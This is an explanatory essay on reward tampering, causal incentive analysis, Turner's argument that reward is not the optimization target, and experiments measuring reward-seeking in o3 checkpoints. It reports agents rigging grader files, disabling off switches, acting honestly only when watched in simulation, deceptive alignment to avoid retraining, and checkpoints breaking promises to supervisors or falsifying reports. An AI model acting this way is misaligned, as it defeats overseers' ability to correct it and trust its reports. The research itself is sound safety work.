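In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), Sober uses the example of the heart, which pumps blood and also makes thumping noises. Every animal with one trait has the other. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini had argued that natural selection, being mindless, cannot favor one of two traits that always occur together. Sober replies that the traits can still differ in what they cause, and that experiments can reveal the difference. A biologist could muffle the heart's sound and see whether the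 animal does any worse, or disable one of two linked genes.

The equivalent experiment on a training setup takes much less work. Developers can take the agent's finished edits, restore the original grader file, rescore the result and compare the rewards. If the rewards are the same, any rise in tampering comes from reward for something else the agent does. The experiment works even if every successful episode in the logs includes tampering, in which case the logs alone can't separate the effect of tampering on reward from the effect of the agent's other actions.

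Knowing what causes the reward doesn't tell us what the policy is aiming at. Some philosophers have tried to draw a similar inference about minds, arguing that what a mental state represents depends on what it was selected for. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, calls an argument of this kind the most common answer to the worry that what a mental state represents is indeterminate, but notes that the argument has been seriously challenged. Learned goals raise much the same problem of indeterminacy, even when the causes of the reward are perfectly clear.

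### Which process adapts

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Whether a trained network fits this definition depends on whether we count its training as part of the system.

Their method adds a *mechanism node* to a diagram for every ordinary variable. The ordinary node holds a value in one episode, such as which way a mouse turned. The mechanism node holds the rule that produces the value, such as the mouse's habit of turning right. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time.

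An experimenter can change either an ordinary variable or a mechanism. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has formed a habit, changes an ordinary variable, and the mouse still turns right. Putting the cheese on the left in 90% of trials changes a mechanism. If the mouse can learn from repeated trials, its habit changes too, and the experimenter draws an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's. The experimenter can use arrows like this to identify the decision-makers in a system.

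The method also separates what an agent values in itself from what it values as a means. The mouse responds to changes in how slippery the ice is because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter breaks that connection and lets the mouse learn about it, the mouse stops adjusting. But it would still respond to changes in where the cheese is, even if getting the cheese had no further consequences.

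A thermostat fails the test for being an agent because it would keep turning the heater on in a cold room even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the learned policy generally does not, because its weights are frozen.

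Suppose training with the grader file in the repository has raised the coding agent's tampering rate to 98%, and the developers then move the grader to a protected machine. If the weights are frozen, the agent keeps tampering. If training resumes, the result depends on whether tampering makes the agent less likely to fix the bug. If the agent rigs the file but also makes a serious attempt at the bug, its expected reward is 0.6 with or without tampering, so the expected gradient is zero and the rate stays at 98%. If it rigs the file instead of working, so that episodes with tampering fix only 20% of bugs, the gradient is 0.0196 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.0078, and the tampering rate slowly falls.

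Kenton and colleagues avoid ties like the one at 0.6 by assuming that an agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good decision rules. Training has no such order, so when two policies earn equal reward, the one it produces depends on where it started and on chance.

A policy with frozen weights can still adapt in some ways. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually change their behavior when they learn that their actions have new consequences, and it is easy to tell them in ordinary language. A current coding agent can also read file permissions or a note in the repository and act differently. To the extent that it does, the policy itself meets this test for agency, and questions about its own goals become harder to avoid.

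The distinction matters for audits. The tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) separates checking a fixed model for unfairness from checking a training procedure. An auditor checks the model by choosing a measure of fairness and computing it, and checks the procedure by asking whether every optimal policy would be unfair. A good result on one check doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

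Mechanism nodes also helped Kenton and colleagues find a gap in the recommender redesign from *Agent Incentives*, which rewards the clicks that a separate model predicts for the original user. In practice, developers usually fit that model to past clicks from people whom earlier recommendations had already influenced. If people reacted differently to the posts, the data would change, then the predictions, and then the policy that training produces. The recommender would be adapting to how its posts change people, although its diagram shows no path from the changed opinions to the reward.

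With the earlier numbers, a click model fitted to users polarized by months of political posts predicts six clicks for political posts and five for apolitical ones. The recommender then goes back to showing political posts, as it did before the redesign.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust the graphical analysis only when no mechanism except the agent's own decision rules responds to changes in other mechanisms. They think this assumption is often reasonable. It probably is for a grader script that nobody edits between runs, but it is doubtful for any reward model that developers retrain on the system's own outputs. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that *Agent Incentives* was probably about a different kind of predictor, but the original diagram cannot show which kind was intended.

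*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects to this approach because nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism nodes, and the algorithm finds an agent in one version but not the other. The paper also calls the algorithm theoretical rather than practical. Even without the algorithm, it is useful to ask what would change if the environment changed, and by what process.

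### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

Training processes also differ in what they adapt to. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* compared four learning algorithms in small environments where something could override the agent's chosen action. Given the same environment and reward, the algorithms learned different policies.

Q-learning updates each estimate of future reward using the reward received plus the highest estimate for any action in the next state, as if the agent will be free to take the best action there. Sarsa uses the estimate for a particular next action instead. The paper tested a "virtual" version, which uses the action the policy would have chosen, and an "empirical" version, which uses the action carried out after any override. Evolution strategies try many slightly different policies and move toward those with the highest total reward.

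In one environment, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables its off switch. In another, the agent can pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but most of its actions then become random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
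| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa calculate as though every chosen action will be carried out, so their calculations include no benefit from disabling the off switch and no harm from drinking. The other two algorithms take overrides into account and therefore avoid both interruption and self-damage. The paper proves that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for a world without overrides, provided they try every action in every state often enough.

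A third environment tested oversight. The agent chooses whether to do a task in reality or in a simulation, and in either place it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In reality, exploiting the flaw earns 3 and completing the task properly earns 2. In the simulation, exploiting the flaw earns 1 and completing the task properly earns nothing. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

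Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned policies that choose reality and try to exploit the flaw in both places. The supervisor stopped these policies every time it caught them in the simulation. Empirical Sarsa learned to choose the simulation and exploit the flaw there. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves honestly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs.

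The paper argues that the Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. It also draws different influence diagrams for different algorithms and omits the override from the one for Q-learning. A diagram of the environment alone can therefore suggest an incentive to avoid interruption that a particular algorithm never acts on.

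These are 2021 results from tiny environments, where the three value-learning algorithms could store a separate estimate for every action in every state. They don't transfer directly to language models. The paper notes that REINFORCE behaves differently from all four algorithms and leaves a precise account of it to future work.

### Actors and critics

Many training systems divide the learning between two components. In an *actor-critic* system, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Training shifts the actor toward actions the critic scores highly and adjusts the critic's scores to match the rewards received.

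In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this case as a problem for incentive analysis. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, a modeler could reasonably treat the critic as the only decision-maker, since the actor follows the critic's scores. Neither the state of the world nor the reward then lies on the path from the critic's scores to its accuracy, so the diagram shows no instrumental control incentive on either, even though the system as a whole is clearly trying to influence both.

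In the coding example, suppose the grader file is in the repository and the critic at first scores tampering and honest work equally, at 0.6. The actor's updates then don't favor tampering. But the occasional tampering episode earns a reward of 1, which moves the critic's score for tampering from 0.6 toward 1. When that score reaches 1, the gradient on the actor's logit is 0.0196 × (1 − 0.6), the same +0.0078 as before. Training therefore teaches the actor to tamper, even though the actor is trained only on the critic's scores and the critic is trained only for accuracy.

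Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents here, with different utilities, so the single-agent test doesn't apply. A diagram of the whole system as one agent that maximizes reward is less detailed but also accurate, and it shows the expected incentives. Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, say the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, although it has no incentive to under the formal definition. For a safety analysis, the single-agent diagram seems the better default.

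### Outer loops

The process that adapts may also be larger than the training algorithm. Krueger and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a policy much like the one in the gradient calculation, a single logit that sets the probability q of one of two actions. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
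|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by 1. The designers wanted agents that care only about the current round, since such agents have no reason to invest in changing their environment. They trained the agents with REINFORCE and gave future rewards no weight. The gradient on the logit for defecting is then q(1 − q) × 0.5, which is always positive, and the agents learned to defect as intended.

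The researchers then added *population-based training*, the same outer loop they had used in their prediction experiment. It replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the agents with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the rewards and the inner training algorithm hadn't changed.

The same rewards favor defection when the selection process compares actions, as REINFORCE does, and cooperation when it compares whole agents, as the outer loop does. REINFORCE takes the previous move as given, so defecting looks better by 0.5. In the outer loop, an agent that defects with probability q in every round earns −q/2 per round on average, so one that always cooperates earns 0.5 more per round than one that always defects.

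This explains why population-based training encouraged cooperation even when it copied agents after every round, which left no time for an investment to pay off. An agent that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating a round ago, so it is already receiving the benefit. Krueger and colleagues found that this correlation could lead to unwanted cooperation even without an outer loop. In three out of five runs, a Q-learning agent that gave no weight to the future kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

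They also built a simulated news recommender in which articles change readers' interests and affect whether readers come back. Adding the outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but it also shifted readers' interests faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Less accurate ones caused less shift with the outer loop than without it, so a test on a weak system could have missed the problem.

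The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the agents through separate copies of the environment so that each agent's investments benefit the next one to arrive. It reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to nearly its original level in most settings but didn't work well in the news simulation.

These experiments used one-parameter policies and a very small network, so they are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about particular systems. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) later applied the idea of selection to what happens after training. It models the deployed copies of a model, or the successive versions of an agent, as a lineage that people continue or discard. All the copies face the same circumstances in each generation. If every copy takes an action that people turn out not to reward, the lineage dies out.

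Selection of this kind can favor a policy that doesn't maximize average reward. Suppose people reward one action in 80% of generations and the alternative in the other 20%, and only the copies that took the rewarded action multiply. Always taking the more popular action earns the most reward on average, but it eventually wipes out the lineage. In the long run, the lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies take that action and 20% take the other. This is a theoretical result and doesn't show that companies select models in this way.

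A simpler outer loop is the choice of which model to release. Suppose several training runs with a protected grader all produce models that fix 60% of bugs, but because of noise the models' tampering rates range from 2% to 10%. The developers compare the models on a benchmark that, through an oversight, reads its result from a grader file in the repository. The model that tampers 2% of the time scores 0.608, and the one that tampers 10% of the time scores 0.64. The developers release the model that tampers most, although no training update favored tampering.

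## The argument that reward is not the optimization target

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that pursue reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, says he believed the opposite when he wrote his PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning. Textbooks describe an agent that learns to maximize reward, and Turner thinks this wording has led researchers to expect trained systems to want reward for its own sake. He calls any reasoning based on that expectation "suspect until otherwise supported". Much of the research on causal incentives also describes its agents as learning to maximize reward.

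### What Turner claims

Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as a system that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. It doesn't need to represent reward explicitly. For example, a coding agent with the grader file in its repository is a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers broken code with a perfect score to working code with a score of zero. Earning perfect scores by fixing bugs doesn't by itself make the agent a reward optimizer.

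"Reward is not the optimization target" argues that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward intrinsically and as their main goal. It also argues that a reward function isn't a kind of utility function, because utilities rank outcomes while a reward triggers a change to the network. A training diagram puts the reward in a diamond, the symbol for utility. This is harmless if the diamond only marks what training scores, but it encourages readers to take the diamond as what the trained agent values.

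The argument for the first claim starts from the idea that a learning update strengthens the thoughts that led to reward. Suppose you eat pizza with friends and the taste triggers reward in your brain. Most of the thoughts that get strengthened, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", have nothing to do with reward. If you had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would have strengthened that thought instead, and with enough repetition you might come to care about reward itself. Turner concludes that the most direct route to becoming a reward optimizer is to already make decisions for the sake of reward.

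Turner's other example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The robot later works out that the button causes its updates. If the robot pressed the button, it would become more likely to press it again, but Turner sees no reason why a robot with trash-related habits would want that.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will reach the policy with the highest expected reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back from rewarding states to the states that lead to them. The agent would eventually travel across the world for cocaine if it were rewarding enough. But these guarantees require the algorithm to cover every possibility. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so Turner says the theorems don't apply "even in spirit".

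The gradient for a single choice contains the factor q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the action, so it is zero for an action the policy never takes, however large the reward. In the discussion under the essay, Turner imagines an agent that has learned to collect raspberries for a reward of 1 and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. The gradient toward going for the blueberry is about 0.0001 if the agent does so once in a million episodes, and zero if it never does. An agent that understood its own training might deliberately avoid the blueberry, because the reward would train it to seek blueberries and collect fewer raspberries. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason.

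This argument shows that reward-seeking isn't guaranteed, but not that models will fail to do the exploration needed to learn it. Although a household robot may never reach its reward button, a coding agent works in the same repository as the grader file, and METR has already caught models editing tests and scoring code.

Turner also answers the objection that training selects for agents with high reward. He says evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it, so selecting for something does not in general produce agents that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favors reaching red objects as strongly as it favors getting reward.

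In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* red-seeking here and selection *for* reaching the goal. An experimenter could reveal the difference by repainting the goal. But if no training episode contains a repainted goal, a policy that seeks red things loses no reward by doing so.

Turner qualifies the essay's argument. He expects intelligent agents to have weaker, secondary values about reward, and he says he hasn't analyzed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from its rewards without planning through a model of the environment. His examples are REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used successor. The essay still contains an older remark that its key lessons apply to the general case, so it's not entirely clear how much the note narrows its claims.

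### Replies from other researchers

Paul Christiano replies that a system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so he expects gradient descent to select for reasoning about reward over time. He considers a model's lower loss a strong reason to expect training to find that model. He also doubts that exploration is the obstacle. Unless developers take extraordinary care with the reward, it differs slightly from task completion even in ordinary episodes, so an agent can benefit from thinking about reward without trying anything unusual.

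Christiano also asked how GPT-3 could have started thinking about the meanings of words if, on Turner's account, training only strengthens thoughts a model already has. Turner accepted this criticism. He had written that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, and he changed this to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, which can also build new computations.

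He didn't accept the rest. He answered that a model's higher score is a reason to expect training to produce it, but doesn't explain the steps by which training gets there. An agent rewarded for finding the exit of a maze has to learn to tell exits from walls, but nothing similar forces it to represent the place in a computer's memory where its reward is stored. He did agree that an agent forced to experience direct control of its reward would come to seek that control, and said his claim was mostly about exploration and about agents that influence their own training.

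In Turner's maze, the reward matches the task exactly. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, asks what happens when it doesn't. He finds Turner's view plausible if reward and task diverge only in extreme cases, such as the AI seizing complete control of its reward, but less plausible if there are always small differences. For instance, an AI trained on human ratings may almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer the rater will like most.

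The effect of small, constant differences can be large. Suppose that a coding agent chooses its edits by predicting its score in 2% of episodes and by thinking about the code in the rest, and that a single logit controls which it does. With exact gradients and a step size of 1:

| When predicting the score earns more | Average gain per episode | Updates to go from 2% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 more, in one episode in 1,000 | 0.0004 | about 140,000 |
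| 0.02 more, in every episode | 0.02 | about 2,800 |

Real networks don't have a logit for motives. A model could also exploit a rater's taste for confident answers by learning to sound confident, without thinking about the rater. But Turner himself notes that if training covers many tasks, from mazes to sonnets, all of them can reinforce thinking about reward, while a task-specific habit like this one is reinforced only in its own setting. He adds that this variety selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

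Steve Byrnes, who studies the brain as a reinforcement learning system, would claim only that trained agents don't *necessarily* pursue reward, which is weaker than Turner's claim. If reward and task completion go together in the first few episodes, the agent could come to want either one, or both, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. An agent that wants to complete the task and understands its situation may then avoid cases where the two diverge. Byrnes doesn't find this reassuring, because an agent could protect bad values in the same way. He agrees with Finnveden that small differences favor pursuing reward if other things are equal. But other things may not be equal, because *regularization*, which penalizes some solutions regardless of reward, can favor a policy that earns slightly less.

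*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* also narrows Turner's claim to say only that a trained policy doesn't necessarily act to maximize the reward function. This weaker claim is much easier to defend, and it is enough to support the criticism of incentive claims.

Wei Dai, another commenter, described how a reward optimizer might develop. A curious agent that receives its reward as an input might notice that this number depends on its behavior and wonder whether to try to increase it. Even if it first decided against this, training could make it slightly more likely to decide in favor. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, replied that policy-gradient training doesn't work that way, because it can't reinforce a decision the agent never makes.

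In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (Turner, 2025), Turner withdraws part of this defense for language models, namely his argument that agents would learn about reward too late for it to become their main goal. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that training can strengthen. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

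The remaining disagreement is largely about whether training can get to a reward-seeking policy from where it starts, which Hubinger and colleagues call *reachability*. Methods like gradient descent improve a model in small steps, so they can miss an excellent policy if the policies around it perform badly. *Physics of RL* treats reward-seeking as something that always does well under reinforcement learning, and examines which starting models and training setups produce it. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means to other ends. It adds that various related motivations share these advantages.

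### Earlier versions of the argument

Chris van Merwijk, a coauthor of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, commented under Turner's essay that the 2019 paper already contained its basic point. The paper describes a trained network that searches for good actions using an objective of its own:

```
θ*   =  the weights θ that maximize  E[ O_base(π_θ) ]
π_θ  =  the policy π that maximizes  E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]
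```

The first line describes training, which searches for weights whose policy scores well on the *base objective*, usually reward. The second describes the network, which selects a policy using its own *mesa-objective*. Training evaluates only the resulting policy, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behavior on the training tasks score equally well. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that once training ends, the network's behavior no longer depends on the base objective.

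Turner objected that the paper calls reward an "objective" and mostly discusses which models training selects rather than how updates build them. Van Merwijk called this a difference in terminology. He said the paper's account of deception makes sense only if training reinforces a model that already exists and understands the training process. Hubinger added that the paper explicitly says nobody knows how to make an agent optimize a specified reward function.

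The essay cites another forerunner, *Utility ≠ Reward*, in which Vladimir Mikulik, also a coauthor of the 2019 paper, distinguishes being optimized by a reward from optimizing for it. Turner later reread it and said he was pleasantly surprised. Van Merwijk seems to be right about the basic idea. Turner mainly adds the account of how reward shapes a network and the prediction that reward won't be the network's main goal.

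Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, disliked Turner's title because it implies that there is only one optimization target. He suggested distinguishing the learning algorithm's target from the policy's. For influence diagrams, this amounts to keeping the training diagram separate from the learned-goal diagram.

### What the argument does to incentive claims

Everitt, Fox and colleagues open *Incentives from a causal perspective* with a line from the investor Charlie Munger: "Show me the incentive, and I'll show you the outcome." Turner challenges this inference from incentive to outcome when the outcome is a trained network's goals.

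The coding agent's reward comes from the grader file in the repository. Rigging the file earns 10 and the honest edit earns 7, so the diagram and these numbers imply an incentive to tamper. But if training has produced an agent that cares about how many tests its code really passes, that agent values the honest edit at 7 and the tampering edit at 2. It will leave the file alone, even if it knows how to get the higher reward.

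Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an "RL agent", in their paper on reward tampering, as any agent that optimizes a reward signal. They can therefore correctly say that a standard RL agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper. Turner asks whether a network trained with PPO is an RL agent in this sense.

The reassuring inference also assumes that reward is what the agent cares about. Without that assumption, protecting the grader doesn't show that the agent has no wish to rig the file in the repository. The policy that aims at a success report from that file would still have reason to rig it. People can't consistently use Turner's argument to dismiss fears of reward-seeking and then rely on the missing incentive to show what the agent wants.

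An agent could even tamper with its reward without valuing reward at all. In a footnote to Turner's essay, Pope remarks that an AI would probably want control of the reward button to prevent updates it wouldn't endorse. Suppose a coding agent cares only about tidy code, G, now and in the future. If the grader file T determines the reward R, and the reward determines its next weights W, the agent can affect its goal in two ways:

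```
D → C → G
D → T → R → W → G
```

An agent that cares about tidy code might rig the grader so that tidy code always scores well and training doesn't make the agent care about something else. The training diagram ends at R, so it can't represent this motive. Protecting the grader prevents the rigging, but the agent could still write code that passes the tests mainly to avoid being changed. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*, in which a model pursues the training objective as a means to its own ends. Arguments of this kind depend on what an agent concludes when it reflects on its situation. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen says that his model leaves out reflection, although reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations.

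Seeing a model edit a grader file therefore doesn't reveal its goal. In a follow-up, Turner distinguishes reward optimization from *specification gaming*, meaning unintended solutions such as hard-coding test answers, and argues that the cheating seen so far is almost entirely specification gaming. One commenter describes a case that is harder to classify, in which an AI told to speed up a function overwrote the timer so that it always returned zero. Another commenter suggests looking at where the AI intervenes on the causal chain leading to the reward, and counts the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera. The location alone doesn't identify the motive, because an agent could overwrite the timer either to make it read zero or to get reward.

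Other commenters asked whether the distinction matters in practice, since a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite. One answer was that if a model optimizes reward, securing the reward function becomes more important and inner alignment stops being a problem. For such a model, the training diagram would also be its learned-goal diagram, and "no incentive to tamper" would describe its motives as well.

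The argument doesn't undermine claims about updates, because Turner's own account of reward is about updates. If tampering earns more reward and the agent sometimes tries it, policy-gradient training makes tampering more common, whatever the agent wants. Whether an existing incentive has this effect depends on exploration. But if no causal path runs from a file to the reward, the agent can't earn more by changing that file, however much it explores.

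Turner advises researchers to stop worrying about finding objectives that are "safe to maximize". This is too strong as advice about reward design, because a bad grader still reinforces bad behavior. Ngo argued similarly in the discussion that if we reward agents for lying, we will tend to get less honest agents, and Turner agreed with this common-sense version. If future models keep learning after release, as some commenters on his follow-up expect, claims about updates will apply to deployed models too.

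### Systems that use reward to make decisions

Turner's restriction to model-free methods leaves out systems that use a reward function when choosing what to do. A simple example is *best-of-n selection*, in which the model produces n candidate answers, a grader or a *reward model* (a network trained to predict ratings) scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

Suppose the coding agent tampers in 2% of its attempts, and each attempt gets its own copy of the repository. The honest edit always passes seven tests, while the tampering edit passes two and rigs the local grader file to report ten. The chance that the system returns a tampering edit is then:

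| Number of attempts | Score from the grader file in the repository | Score from a protected copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 16 | 28% | almost 0% |
| 100 | 87% | almost 0% |

The system chooses among the network's proposed edits by comparing their scores, so a diagram with the score as its utility describes that final choice. This involves no weight changes and doesn't require the network to want a high score. If the grader is protected, rigging the file no longer raises an edit's score. But an edit that fixes the bug and also rigs the file still ties with an honest one, so the system could select either. The diagram also doesn't explain why the network proposed those edits.

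Explicit planners also compare options using a reward function, which they apply to the predicted consequences of different plans. Everitt and colleagues study several of these planners in the rocks-and-diamonds grid world, where certain tiles change the reward function. The function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds by mistake, and it is corrected if the agent passes the user.

Let S_t be the state of the world at time t and Θ_t the reward function in force at that time. At time k, a standard planner maximizes the first sum below. The alternative, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for programs that can rewrite themselves, is to judge all future states by the current reward function:

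```
standard planner:         sum over future t of  R(S_t; Θ_t)
current reward function:  sum over future t of  R(S_t; Θ_k)
```

The standard planner tampers with the tiles because changing later reward functions can increase its total reward. A planner that uses the current reward function gains nothing directly from such a change. But if it predicts that a corrected reward function will make it collect diamonds later, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Its causal diagram has a path from its action through the next reward function to its next action, and from there to the outcome that its current reward function evaluates.

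Everitt and colleagues remove this path by having the planner ignore how a change to its reward function would affect its later choices. It plans as though it will keep pursuing the current function, so it gains nothing by avoiding the user or stepping on the tiles. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds as intended. These planners explicitly calculate the quantity in the utility node, so the incentive analysis describes how they choose.

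The diagram still has to be right. For the last planner, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function can't directly affect the rest of the world, and that the reward for a state doesn't depend on which reward function is in force when the agent reaches it. The first assumption fails if, for example, other agents can inspect the reward function. The planner might then change its reward function to persuade them that it will cooperate.

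Hubinger and colleagues discuss planners in which programmers write the search procedure but a network supplies the objective. Such a planner explicitly optimizes the network's output, which may differ from the reward used in training. If the utility node contains the training reward, the diagram describes how the network learned to score plans. The node has to contain the network's score for the diagram to describe how the planner chooses between plans.

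## Evidence on when trained models pursue reward

If a model pursues reward, its training diagram also describes its goals. Testing whether a model pursues reward is hard, because a model that pursues a high score and one that pursues the task itself behave identically whenever the grader rewards doing the task. Adding new kinds of task may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will earn full reward on those too.

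### Opposed beliefs about the grader

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, worked with OpenAI on a way to tell such models apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, an automated check in an evaluation, or a monitor after release. A model may seek reward when it writes code but not when it chats. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer is stricter, because the model must reliably prefer reward to the finished task.

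The obvious experiment states the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may notice that this is a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users against the grader because graders would reward that choice, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty to users. Another model thought the grader's stated preference was a trap.

The researchers therefore gave the model its beliefs through further training. *Synthetic document finetuning* trains a model on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks, that are written as though some claim were true, so that the model treats the claim as background knowledge. The documents described only what various parties prefer. If they had shown AI models acting on those preferences, the model could have imitated that behavior.

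Most of the beliefs were about Python style, such as whether to build a list with a for-loop or a one-line "comprehension". Neither style is more correct than the other, so a model has little reason of its own to switch. The researchers tested the grader against three alternatives: users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law. The law served as a control because a coding model should have little reason to think about it.

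Early trials changed the model's belief about one party at a time. The results were impossible to interpret because a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too. In one trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions.

The final design gives two copies of a model opposite beliefs. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

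```
gap =  logit R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops)
     − logit R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)
```

A positive gap means the model's output fits the grader's preference, and a negative gap means it fits the users'. Using logits keeps the measure sensitive when a model already uses one style nearly all the time. Each copy trained on roughly 9,200 documents, or about 20 million tokens (word fragments), with equal amounts about each party.

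To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. In the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, the average gap between the two copies' comprehension rates was 86 percentage points in the grader's favor, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. According to the companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the gap changed far less in a cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5. This matched Redwood's impression that Kimi K2.5 had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

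### Broken promises in o3

The main experiment used *checkpoints*, copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that taught it to solve hard problems. None of these checkpoints had received safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and EU law, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little over training. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

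The researchers then varied the model's beliefs about honesty. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
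|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint and roughly doubled them in the earlier one. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

The late checkpoint broke promises at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any documents, so that rate is not evidence that the documents taught it to break them. The belief that the grader rewards honesty brought the rate down. The checkpoint may already have assumed that graders care about completion, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Reward-seeking also made the model behave well in one condition. It kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, even though it also believed that its developer's leadership wanted the task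 done at all costs.

Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that an unnoticed difference between the documents could favor one party, and that in some environments the models often failed to recall what they had learned. Poor recall would probably make the gaps too small, while a bias in the documents could make them too large. But such a bias wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew over training, since the documents stayed the same.

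The finding may not extend to other models. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, and Olmo's reinforcement learning was probably much less extensive than o3's, so both results can be right. Still, the Olmo result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward.

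### What models write about graders

Current models usually reason in text before they answer, and this text sometimes mentions reward. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied the same o3 training run. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. One checkpoint, filling in a survey for a fictional safety board, wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation".

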